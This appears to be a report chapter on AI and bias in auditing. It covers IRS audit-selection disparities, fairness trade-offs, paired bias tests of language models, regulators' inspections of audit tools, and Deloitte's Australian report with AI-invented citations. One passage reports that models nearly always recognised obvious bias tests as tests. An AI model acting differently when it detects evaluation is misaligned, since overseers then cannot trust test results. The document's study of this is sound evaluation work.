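After one reviewer approves an output, a senior, a manager and a partner may still review it, and the older studies show that different ranks find different errors. But if they all see the same fluent AI draft first, it could anchor them all, and the later reviewers may assume that someone below them has read the source. None of the experiments with auditors described here had a team review text written by a language model. A firm could test this by having juniors write half of a set of working papers and an AI write the other half, seeding the same errors in both halves, and sending all the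 papers through the normal chain of review without telling reviewers which are which.

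## Statistical tests for bias in audit selection

Each selection a biased tool makes can look reasonable by itself. For example, a tax authority's tool might pick an unmarried father for audit because official records don't confirm that the child he claims for is his. But a comparison of thousands of selections might show that the tool picks Black fathers more often than other fathers who make the same mistakes.

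US tax audits provide the most detailed evidence of this kind. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (*The Quarterly Journal of Economics*), analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. They estimate that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS doesn't record anyone's race.

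### Estimating race from names and addresses

The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. The calculation starts with the odds for the whole population and adjusts them for each clue:

odds of being Black = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × area ratio

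Each ratio compares how common the name or area is among Black people with how common it is among everyone else. In an invented example, 12% of the population is Black, so the starting odds are 0.12 / 0.88, or 0.136. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people, the surname twice as common and the area four times as common, the odds rise to 3.27, a probability of 77%.

The formula assumes that the three clues are independent among people of the same race, which Elzayn and colleagues consider unlikely. They tested the estimates against North Carolina voter records, in which about 2.5 million matched taxpayers had reported their own race. The estimates were reasonably accurate.

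They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. In the weighted estimate, a taxpayer with a 77% probability counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. The regression estimate fits a straight line to the relationship between probability and audits, and takes the difference between its values at 0% and 100%. If b is the probability and Y is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, the formulas are

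weighted gap = ΣbY / Σb − Σ(1 − b)Y / Σ(1 − b)

regression gap = Σ(Y − Ȳ)(b − b̄) / Σ(b − b̄)²

where Ȳ and b̄ are averages. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers have a probability of 80% and 9,000 have a probability of 10%, and the authority audits 20 of the 1,000 and 45 of the 9,000. The weighted audit rates are 1.21% for Black taxpayers and 0.54% for the rest, a gap of 0.67 percentage points. The regression line rises from 0.5% to 2% as the probability goes from 10% to 80%, which gives a gap of 2.14 points.

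The weighted estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, because the weighting mixes the two groups. The regression estimate is too high if audits become more common as that probability rises among people of the same race. This might happen if people with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes and the IRS audits low earners more. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Both held for taxpayers as a whole in the North Carolina records, and records from six other states gave similar results.

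### Where the gap arose

Among all taxpayers, the estimated gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. On the lower estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Almost all of the difference came from audits by post. The researchers found comparable gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

Most of the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and moderate incomes and can pay them more than they owe in tax. The gap was 1.96 to 2.90 percentage points among claimants and only 0.10 to 0.18 points among everyone else. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people, but this explains only about a fifth of the overall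 gap. The difference in audit rates between Black and non-Black claimants accounts for 70–73%, though that share depends on the method used to divide the gap, and other reasonable methods give figures from 32% to 83%.

The IRS selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns through a program called the Dependent Database. The program flags returns using rules and several risk scores, and no examiner reviews the selection. The news site FedScoop reports that official reviewers in 2024 found that a machine-learning model gives a return a risk score after the program flags it. The IRS keeps the details confidential, so it is unclear how much of the 2014 gap came from machine learning and how much from rules.

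### What the model was looking for

Elzayn and colleagues built their own models to find out what could produce such a gap. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which the IRS carries out to measure how accurate returns are. Ordinary audits were a poor guide because they reveal errors only on returns the IRS chose to examine.

They simulated auditing 1.45% of the EITC claimants in this sample, the same share as the IRS audited in practice. One goal was to find the largest overclaims of the EITC and two similar credits, and the other was to find the most underreported tax from any source. For each goal, they ranked returns once by the true amounts from the random audits and once by the predictions of a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees.

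| Returns selected by | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's real process | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the goal reversed the gap. The largest credit overclaims usually involved a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim for, and Black claimants made this mistake more often (about 27% of returns, compared with 16% for other claimants). One likely reason is that the rules don't let people claim for an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. The largest amounts of underreported tax, however, came from people who hid so much business income that they seemed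 to qualify for the credit, and they were disproportionately non-Black.

The IRS has publicly described the Dependent Database as a way to find people who aren't eligible for credits. The simulation with that goal also produced audit rates close to the real ones. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the choice of goal contributed to the gap, because the random forests only approximate a confidential system.

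The returns that the model selected for total underreporting had an average of $10,164 in underreported tax, compared with $5,952 for those it selected for credit overclaims. But selecting for total underreporting would raise the share of EITC returns with substantial business income from 3% of the selection to 93%. Auditing one of these returns costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants, at least at first.

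Prediction errors also seem to have played a part. If the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits, the gap would still have been 1.08 points, instead of 1.96. One source of error was the birth records the IRS used to check family relationships. The father's details were missing for 54% of the children on Black claimants' returns and 37% of those on other claimants' returns, so the IRS was less able to confirm that a Black father was entitled to claim. When the researchers removed six inputs strongly associated with race, their credit model found about as much underreported tax with a much smaller gap.

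### The IRS's response

In a letter to a senator in May 2023, Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, acknowledged the disparity and promised to address it. The agency's first large change was to audit fewer EITC claimants. It started 86,521 EITC audits in the 2024 financial year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS.

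Fewer audits reduce the burden on everyone but don't necessarily make the selection fairer. If the IRS had halved both audit rates in the table, the gap would have fallen from 1.96 percentage points to 0.98, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited as the other group.

In 2024 the IRS also largely replaced its old model for selecting returns with a new scoring model, still within the Dependent Database. It developed two machine-learning pilots. One is an alternative to the database's rules for choosing EITC returns, and the other looks for false business expenses, which follows from the researchers' finding about underreported income. TIGTA reported in May 2025 that the IRS had no results yet and hadn't set any goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year, and planned to estimate race from names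 and addresses as the researchers had.

A year earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported a problem with how the IRS judged its system (*Tax Enforcement*, 2024). The IRS's main measure was the "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no additional revenue. If a taxpayer doesn't answer the IRS's letters, the agency usually disallows the credit and counts the audit as a success, even though the claim may have been valid. The IRS's own research found that Black taxpayers were more likely not to respond. Because past results inform future audit plans, the IRS could end up selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people who break the rules.

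GAO recommended calculating the rate without these cases and made five other recommendations. It also found that some of the database's risk scores varied by sex and that the IRS hadn't updated them since 2001. The IRS agreed to all six recommendations, but GAO still listed them as open in July 2026. GAO's latest progress notes, however, were from January 2025.

The IRS now has fewer people to do this work. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), between January and May 2025 the research division, which estimates taxpayers' race, lost 63 employees who worked on AI. The team that governs the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. By December 2025, the IRS had carried out only 2 of the 16 recommendations in three earlier GAO reports, including the 2024 report. IRS officials warned that fewer audits would leave less data for training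 new models and updating old ones.

There seems to be no published estimate yet of whether the new scoring model has narrowed the gap.

### Equal audit rates or equal error rates

TIGTA wanted the IRS to set a measurable goal, but people disagree about what fair selection means. IRS officials told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their demographic group. Others might want each group to face the same audit rate. If one group underpays more often than another, a useful tool can't meet both standards.

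Suppose two hypothetical groups each contain 10,000 taxpayers, and 2,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B have underpaid. The tax authority can audit 2,650 people in total. It can use one threshold that gives both groups the same error rates, or set a separate threshold for each group so that the audit rates match.

| | Group A, equal error rates | Group B, equal error rates | Group A, equal audit rates | Group B, equal audit rates |
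|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underpayers audited | 1,200 (60%) | 600 (60%) | 1,050 (52.5%) | 675 (67.5%) |
| Honest taxpayers audited | 400 (5%) | 450 (5%) | 275 (3.4%) | 650 (7.2%) |
| Audit rate | 16% | 10.5% | 13.25% | 13.25% |
| Audits that find an error | 75% | 57% | 79% | 51% |

The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If p is the share of a group that has underpaid, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the group's audit rate is pd + (1 − p)f. When d and f are the same for both groups, the difference between their audit rates is

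(p_A − p_B) × (d − f)

This is zero only if both groups underpay equally often or the tool selects honest people as often as underpayers, which would make it useless.

The argument for equal error rates is that an honest taxpayer's chance of an audit shouldn't depend on what other members of their group do. With equal audit rates, an honest taxpayer in group B is about twice as likely to be audited as one in group A. The authority also finds 75 fewer underpayers for the same number of audits.

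The argument for equal audit rates is that audits burden honest people too. For low earners, an audit often freezes their refund and can discourage them from claiming benefits they are entitled to. A higher rate of error may also reflect complicated rules more than dishonesty, as with unmarried partners and their children. Equal audit rates are also easier to check, because nobody has to find out who underpaid. TIGTA said it was unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race, although Elzayn and colleagues measured it by combining random audits with their estimates of race.

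Another possible standard is that audits should find errors equally often in each group. Equal error rates don't achieve this either. Only 57% of audits in group B find an error, so its members could reasonably complain that the authority audits them on weaker grounds. But what a high success rate shows depends on how success is defined, and the IRS counted unanswered letters as successes.

Elzayn and colleagues found that Black claimants were audited at a higher rate than others, both overall and among people who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so the gap is hard to defend under either of the two main standards. Selecting by the true amount of underreported tax would treat people with equal underreporting equally, but it would audit non-Black claimants at more than twice the rate of Black claimants. Comparing error rates also requires a definition of noncompliance, and in the simulations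 the choice of definition determined which group the IRS would audit more.

A selection process that audits each race at the same rate can still be unfair across income groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the IRS had recently audited the lowest earners at the same rate as the highest, even though both the share of people who understate their tax and the average correction rise with income.

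### Changing one trait at a time

An audit firm has far fewer cases than the IRS, but it can create test cases. In a paired test, the firm gives a tool two copies of a client's file that differ in only one trait, such as the client's country, its sector or an executive's name. If the tool's risk ratings differ consistently over many pairs, the trait is affecting them.

Suppose a firm makes two copies of each of 500 files, giving the finance director a Polish name in one and an English name in the other. The tool treats both copies alike in 460 pairs. It flags only the copy with the Polish name in 28 pairs, and only the copy with the English name in 12. If the name made no difference, either copy would be equally likely to be the one flagged in each of these 40 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.7% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of bias, although the tool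 treated the copies differently in only 8% of the pairs.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test language models' ratings of fraud or audit risk in this way, so the closest evidence comes from other fields. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. They also planted disparities of known sizes and confirmed that their method could detect them.

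These results don't show that a model that rates audit risk is unbiased, since bias can differ from task to task. They do show that a test's design can easily affect its result. When a test was obvious, the models nearly always identified it as a test. When two applications differed only in the applicant's race, or only in a hobby, the models always rated them as tied. They also favoured whichever candidate came first, by as much as any demographic effect in the study. A firm should therefore make its test files look like ordinary work and have the tool rate each one separately. If it does compare files side by side, it should repeat each comparison in the opposite order.

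The tool's ratings may also vary for reasons unrelated to the trait. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency medicine, includes a useful control for this. Besides changing patients' gender, the study swapped some names for others from the same gender and racial group, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. If ratings change as much after a name swap as after a change of gender, the apparent bias may only be noise.

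Writing the second copy of a file can introduce errors. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that an AI asked to rewrite a CV for a different demographic group may also change how qualified the person seems. In a client file, the AI might make the finance director sound less experienced. It is safer to replace the name automatically and leave every other word unchanged.

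Synthetic sentences may be good enough for some bias tests. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the bias of 16 models towards named politicians, companies and countries, and found that results from synthetic sentences correlated strongly with results from real benchmarks. This helps firms that can't use clients' files for testing, though the paper didn't test the models on audit work.

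A difference in rating between paired files may reflect real risk rather than bias. An executive's name should have no effect on the rating, but a client's country or sector may matter. A construction company that estimates its profit on unfinished projects can be riskier to audit than a shop with the same revenue. The firm should decide before the test how large a difference it would accept for each trait, or it may end up justifying whatever the tool does.

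A paired test can also miss the kind of bias Elzayn and colleagues found. Race was not an input to the IRS's system, so two returns that differed only in the taxpayer's race would have received the same treatment. The gap came from the choice of goal and from missing records, both of which affected Black taxpayers more. An audit tool could similarly ignore an executive's nationality but penalise clients whose documents come from a foreign registry that it reads badly. To find this bias, the firm would have to compare how often the tool flags real clients in each group, and have auditors examine a random sample of files from both groups, including files the tool did not flag.

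## Field data, inspections and surveys from firms

The IRS can estimate what its selection system misses because it also audits some taxpayers at random. Evidence from AI in everyday use rarely includes such a random recheck. It comes from software logs, regulators' inspections and surveys, which mostly cover errors and weaknesses that somebody noticed. These sources can't provide a detection rate, because that also requires a count of the errors nobody caught.

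### Bookkeepers and a confidence score

The main field study covers bookkeeping rather than audit. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transaction entries from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The maker of the AI accounting software partnered with them and supplied the data.

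The software suggests how to classify a transaction and attaches a confidence score. For one of Larkfell's £900 repair bills, it might suggest "equipment" with 55% confidence, and the bookkeeper can accept that or change it to "repairs".

Experience seems to affect how accountants respond to low-confidence output. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was marked as uncertain. Choi and Xie, quoted by CFO Dive, write more cautiously that less experienced accountants may rely on the AI despite a low confidence score, or may make too little use of its suggestions. If juniors do both, they are worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and a general warning to be careful would correct only their over-reliance.

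Seniority does not offer complete protection either. MIT Sloan quotes Choi and Xie's concern that accountants in general still tend to follow the AI when it suggests diverging categories for an uncertain transaction.

Most of the published effect sizes measure productivity. Accountants who used the AI supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to work such as quality assurance and talking to clients. Their firms closed the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed.

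Neither of the last two results measures accuracy, though Choi and Xie treat both as signs of better financial reporting. In Murray's example, a more detailed ledger splits payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals. That ledger would be just as detailed if a bonus were wrongly recorded as a meal. An early close is useful to managers, but it could also mean that someone spent less time checking.

The number of times accountants step in doesn't measure accuracy either. Suppose Larkfell's tool classifies 1,000 transactions and gets 40 wrong. It gives 100 of them a low confidence score, including 24 of the errors. An experienced bookkeeper reviews only those 100 and corrects 20 errors. Another 20 remain, including 16 in the 900 transactions the tool scored with higher confidence. The detection rate is 50%, but nobody could work that out from the log, which records only the 20 corrections. If a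 junior makes only 5 corrections the next month, a manager can't tell whether the junior was careless or the tool made fewer mistakes.

Choi and Xie acknowledge in *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), the public registration of their planned experiment, that firms in the field data also chose to use AI. Well-run firms may adopt new software sooner and may close their books faster even without AI. To address this, the researchers planned to recruit about 300 accountants. One hundred would do tasks such as classifying transactions and reconciling accounts, with 50 randomly assigned to use AI and 50 to work without it, and the other 200 would answer a survey.

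Choi and Xie have since analysed a pilot experiment relevant to the potential impact of AI errors. They call the analysis preliminary, so it is a weak basis for estimating how many errors accountants let through. A full version could provide that estimate, because researchers who set the tasks can know the right answers.

The survey has a narrow sample. According to the blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), nine of the 277 accountants worked for the partner firm and almost all the others used its software. Even so, only about 10% used AI every day, and another 10% had never tried it. Murray reports that 62% were concerned about AI errors, while nearly half said the tools helped them meet deadlines more reliably and improve accuracy.

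Murray also notes that the tools had had little effect on audit. Auditors may behave differently, since checking other people's figures is their job. But there may be nobody after them to catch their mistakes, the way they can catch a bookkeeper's.

### When low confidence is the wrong signal

A small audit pilot shows why stepping in at low confidence may not be the best habit. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a tool that extracts data from credit card statements so that auditors can test every transaction instead of a sample. Its average confidence was 0.781. Yet for the three fields the auditors needed, precision and recall were both close to 100%. (Here the terms describe the extraction itself, meaning that nearly all the extracted values were right and the tool found nearly all the values it should have.)

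If the scores had matched the real error rate, roughly one value in five would have been wrong. The comparison is inexact because the average covers all the extracted fields, while the accuracy figures cover only three. Still, a firm that sent everything below 0.9 to a reviewer would probably have done a lot of unnecessary checking. The researchers intended the score to help set priorities, not to measure correctness.

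All the statements came from one card issuer and had similar layouts, and the researchers attribute the good results to this. A client's supplier invoices would be a harder test.

### What the largest UK firms measured

Regulators can demand documents that researchers never see. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC certify and monitor automated tools, including ordinary data analysis tools as well as AI.

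| Stage | What the firms did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | All six tested whether tools worked as intended and gave reliable output | Some had no formal written policy, and some older tools had never gone through formal certification |
| Recording a tool's limits | Two firms listed limitations or restrictions on the certification form | Others left this to training and guidance |
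| In use | Firms counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage licences | No firm formally measured the effect on audit quality |
| After a change | Most firms certified the tool again | Firms generally had no formal way to spot changes that called for this and relied on the tool's owner |

The third row matters most for catching off-norm output. A firm could report that 400 teams had used a tool without knowing whether it had helped any of them. One firm set usage targets, which could be harmful if teams met them by using a tool on unsuitable clients.

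The arrangement in the last row works only if the owner hears about the change. Gina Montgomery of the accounting firm Armanino says in Accounting Today's *Humans* that vendors often change how a model behaves without notice. Two of the six firms asked owners to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed, and one recertified every tool at least every three years. A fixed interval does not depend on anyone noticing a change, but three years is a long time between checks on a language model.

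Firms give less central attention to tools that a team builds for a single audit. The team usually certifies such a tool itself by filling in a form, and the FRC found that some forms didn't make clear whether teams had to complete them. Some firms also let a tool skip central certification if only a few teams used it. This saves effort, but the people who want to use the tool also decide whether it is good enough.

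The FRC based the review on firms' answers, meetings, policy documents and a small sample of tools. It didn't measure the tools' error rates. The evidence is fairly old, because the FRC sent its questions in April 2024. At that time, the firms were using generative AI only for assistance, such as chatbots. All six firms knew that their certification processes might not cover the risks of AI and were planning to change them.

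By July 2026, some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write documentation, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). The FRC inspected 116 audits for that review. It judged that 79% were good or needed only limited improvements, the same share as the year before, and that three audits needed significant improvements.

The inspections weren't designed to test AI, so the stable result offers little reassurance about it. The FRC sorts its main findings by area of the audit. For example, it found problems in 49% of the inspections that covered write-downs of long-term assets and 24% of those that covered revenue. The findings don't show whether the auditors in those cases had used AI, or whether AI would have helped.

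One cause that firms gave for poor work was that senior reviewers and specialists sometimes got involved too late to challenge the team effectively. If the same people are expected to catch errors in AI drafts, they may not see a draft until it has already shaped weeks of work.

### Flags that auditors over-trusted or ignored

Canada's audit regulator, CPAB, found in its *2025 Interim Inspections Results* (2025) that some auditors who used tools to search for outliers tested only the transactions the tools flagged. They treated the absence of a flag as evidence about the rest. The tools search a company's transactions using set criteria or algorithms. A common criterion is an unusual pair of accounts, such as a sale with no matching entry in cash or customer debts. In one audit, the auditors performed no further procedures on about 98% of the company's revenue.

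At Larkfell, 98% of revenue would be £7.84 million. That would probably include the hotel sale, since sales on credit use a very common pair of accounts. The tool could have worked as designed, with every flag correct, and the auditor would still have had too little evidence, a problem that no benchmark of the tool would have revealed.

CPAB also found auditors who relied heavily on cash receipts as proof that a company had earned its revenue. If the hotel had paid for its desks in June, a tool could have matched the payment to the sale. But the desks left in July, and a payment doesn't show when goods were delivered.

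CPAB gives these as examples and doesn't say how many audits had the same fault. By the end of September 2025, it had inspected 59 audits by the four largest firms and found significant deficiencies of any kind in nine. It chooses high-risk audits and warns readers not to apply the results to all of a firm's work.

The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, found the opposite mistake, in which auditors did too little about what a tool had flagged. For *12 bouwstenen voor beheerst gebruik van audit-tooling* (2025) ("12 building blocks for the controlled use of audit tools"), AFM staff visited 13 firms. At several, auditors had used a tool to compare flows of money and goods, to check that sales were real and were recorded in the right year. The tool found exceptions that needed investigation, but the auditors didn't follow up all of them, and for those they did, they didn't use delivery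 notes to confirm delivery.

Such a tool might well flag Larkfell's hotel sale. An auditor who then checked only the June invoice would clear the flag and miss the error the software had caught. The calculation for a chain of checks counts this as a reviewer dismissing a real error, and it may happen more often than firms know. The AFM found that firms often left their tools' monitoring functions unused, so misuse and technical faults could go unnoticed.

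Many firms didn't have reliable figures for how much they used their tools. On average, they estimated usage for 74% of tools, measured it for 20%, and had no information about the other 6%. At one firm, however, managers had a dashboard that showed every exception a tool had raised and how the auditor had dealt with it. With that record, a firm could calculate each tool's precision and find teams that closed exceptions too easily, but it couldn't see the exceptions that the tool failed to raise.

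Nearly all the Dutch firms used generative AI to some extent, for example to summarise minutes or as a sounding board when assessing risks. Audit files didn't always show where they had used it. In one of the AFM's examples of bad practice, a firm had no policy on how to assess answers from a tool that didn't point to source documents. In another, an auditor copied a persuasive conclusion straight into the file. The AFM doesn't say how common either problem was.

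It also describes some better practices. Some auditors assessed the risks themselves before asking the AI for anything they had overlooked, which should reduce anchoring. One tool required users to confirm that they had validated the output before moving to the next step. Users could confirm this without checking the output, so it would be useful to know how often they confirmed one that was wrong.

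The AFM goes further than most regulators on measurement. It suggests that firms set expected results for approved prompts and rerun those prompts when the model changes, or track measures such as precision and recall over time. It doesn't report any firm's results. The AFM planned to examine the use of technology in audits more closely from 2026, according to *AI verovert de auditpraktijk* (2026), an article in the Dutch professional magazine Accountant.

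### A better inspection record in the US

In 2024, PCAOB staff spoke to the largest US firms and several others, and the PCAOB reported that these firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research. This early evidence came from conversations rather than inspections, and it is now out of date because firms have since built a lot of AI into their audit platforms.

A more recent result looks like evidence that AI improves audits. The share of EY's inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 28% in 2024 to 5% in 2025, according to *AI* (2026), a post for corporate lawyers. The PCAOB puts an audit in this group if its inspectors think the firm didn't obtain enough evidence to support its audit opinion. EY attributed the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI.

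AI may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of the training and the changes in how EY divided up its work, which were part of the same investment, and there is no comparison group of similar EY audits without the new tools. Inspection deficiencies are also different from AI errors. The Canadian auditor who left 98% of revenue untested could have had a deficient audit even if every AI output was correct. Another auditor might collect plenty of evidence and still miss a figure that a tool had misread.

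### Errors that reached the board

Surveys come closest to counting errors that got past every check. In 2026, Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, surveyed executives in finance, audit and sustainability about AI. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 26% said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or the board. Hodge, in Compliance Week, describes these as errors the organisation had not picked up before it shared the output.

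In the same survey, 84% of executives were somewhat or very confident that AI output in an annual report would be accurate even without human review. Accounting Today calls this "likely a false confidence". At least 10% of the executives must have been both confident in AI and among the 26% who knew of an error that had got out, since the two shares add up to 110%. Those views may be consistent, because someone can know of one mistake and still expect the next report to be right.

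The 26% is a share of executives, not of AI outputs or companies. One misspelled name would count as much as a dozen wrong profit figures. The result also depends on how thoroughly internal auditors check. One company might let 10 AI errors reach its board and have internal auditors who find 6, while another lets 50 through and never checks. An executive at the first company would answer yes and one at the second would answer no, so the company with better auditing would look worse. If the figure rises next year, AI output may have got worse or internal audit may have improved.

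Workiva also has a commercial interest in the survey's results. Its chief accounting officer told Accounting Today that generic AI tools can't trace numbers back to their source and that companies need to know where their data came from, a need that reporting software can meet. This interest doesn't make the survey wrong, but the article omits the number of respondents and how Workiva found them.

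The article cites other surveys that found the same gap. In a survey by the accounting firm Schellman, 65% of professionals who oversee AI in their organisations reported an AI-related incident or near-miss in the previous two years. Parseur, which sells software for extracting data from documents, found that 88% of US business leaders were confident in the data feeding their analytics and AI systems, but 69% discovered errors in data extracted from documents at least sometimes. Those errors did not necessarily come from AI.

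Schellman's question would have been more useful if it had asked about near-misses and incidents separately. A near-miss is an error that someone caught in time, and an incident is one that nobody did. In *Humans*, Montgomery describes a near-miss in which an AI system ordering gloves for a medical organisation confused 20 boxes with 20 cases, and a manual review stopped the order. A company with 30 near-misses and 10 incidents caught 75% of its known errors. If another 20 errors never came to light, it caught only 50% of all its errors. A rate based on known errors is therefore an upper limit, and it will overstate the true rate most at companies that rarely look for errors.

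### How much output anyone checks

In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its content before use. A similar share said that employees checked 20% or less. *Humans*, which reports these results, gives no sample size and doesn't limit them to accounting. Audit firms may well check more.

The share of outputs reviewed limits how many errors review can catch. If people check a random 20% of outputs and catch 77% of the errors in them, they catch about 15% of all errors. Checking the riskiest outputs instead would raise that figure if the method for choosing them works. A high share doesn't guarantee careful review, since a company where people glance at each output for two seconds could truthfully say that it reviews 100%.

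Consumers seem to check AI output much less. A survey of web users by ExplodingTopics, a company that analyses trends, found that only 8% regularly verify information from AI. Web users generally have less reason to check it than auditors do.

David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, told Accounting Today that about 95% of the AI errors he had seen were small hallucinations that someone had copied and pasted without review. This figure is one person's impression, and it may reflect which errors are easy to notice more than which are common.

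More is known about how many firms use AI than about how they check it. The AICPA and its technology company CPA.com collected responses from 54 US firms of various sizes. WICPA's *New report outlines audit transformation road map* (2025) reports that more than three-quarters used AI or advanced automation, and nearly as many had no formal written plan for changing how they audit. A firm without such a plan may still review AI output carefully, so the lack of one isn't evidence of poor checking.

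Managers may not know the answers to some of these questions. In a survey of professionals by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, 22.4% said they got permission before using AI, and 21.7% felt no need to. A firm can't log, test or review a chatbot it doesn't know about. If a wrong figure from one of these chatbots ends up in a working paper and someone finds it, it will look like the auditor's own mistake.

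## Errors that reached publication by the large audit firms

Between August 2025 and July 2026, outsiders exposed false references or unsupported claims in eight reports from Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Governments paid for two as consulting work, and the firms published the other six to promote their expertise. None was an audit opinion. The cases show what kinds of error got past the firms' own reviews, but not how often this happens, because nobody has checked a representative sample of the firms' work.

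### Deloitte's assurance review in Australia

The Australian case is the closest to audit work. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte for an "independent assurance review" of the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte was to compare the system's code with the law and the department's policy, then issue a Statement of Assurance and a final report. The contract was worth A$439,000, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025).

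Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025 to Australia's Department of Finance, which later released it under freedom of information law. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could analyse the code with a tool based on ChatGPT. At the end of the job, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, for two small publishing tasks. The tasks were to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the draft citations, using a full list of sources that the team supplied.

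These tasks were riskier than they may have seemed, because a model told to complete a citation may invent the missing part. Deloitte admitted in the letter that the tools had produced inaccurate citations. It said that the team had been trained to check AI output against sources, and that a review before publication had corrected some errors but not all. It didn't say how many errors the review corrected, so the review's detection rate is unknown.

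The client, DEWR, also checked the references. On 1 July, three days before the date of the final report, a DEWR official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", which DEWR later released. The list included three links that led to error pages and several others broken by a stray space. The official didn't mention any invented sources. Checking links could not have exposed the worst of the invented sources, because their citations had no links.

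On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent DEWR and Deloitte a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed in Deloitte's report. The report attributed two books to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that didn't seem to exist. It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney, and the journalist noted that part of that article's argument conflicted with the point Deloitte had cited it to support. According to Storyboard18, Christopher Rudge identified the errors as hallucinations.

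Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the substance. It rejected the criticism of how it had used Carney's work and sent a list of corrected references. Deloitte used one book chapter to replace a non-existent book that six footnotes had cited, each with different pages. In place of Adams's supposed article on social security, it offered her article on the structure of the information commissioner's office, along with a second source by other authors. The new sources may be real and relevant, but a source found after publication can't show what the original conclusion was based on. An auditor who replaced a missing delivery note with a document found later would have the same problem.

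Five days later the journalist pointed out further errors, including one in the body of the report, which showed that Deloitte's first assurance about the extent of the errors was wrong. Deloitte had quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, but the order has no such paragraphs and doesn't contain the quotation. The report also misspelled the judge's name and, in three places, gave the case a reference number that belongs to an unrelated migration case.

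DEWR's files include a later recheck of every reference. The checker labelled about a third of the final report's roughly 140 entries "Review required". Many of the problems were small, such as a wrong date or a misspelled name, but the checker could not find the source for several entries. The recheck also shows that a person can miss a repeated error. Five footnotes cited an ombudsman's report as number 3 of 2017, when it was number 2. The checker flagged the wrong number in three of them and marked the other two "Accurate".

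In a letter dated 8 September, the department's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, disputed part of Deloitte's account. Her letter, released by DEWR, states that Deloitte had apologised for the errors but had never told the department that AI caused them. She also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, about 22% of the contract's value. DEWR later confirmed that Deloitte would repay it. (The figure of US$290,000 in some news coverage is the value of the whole contract.)

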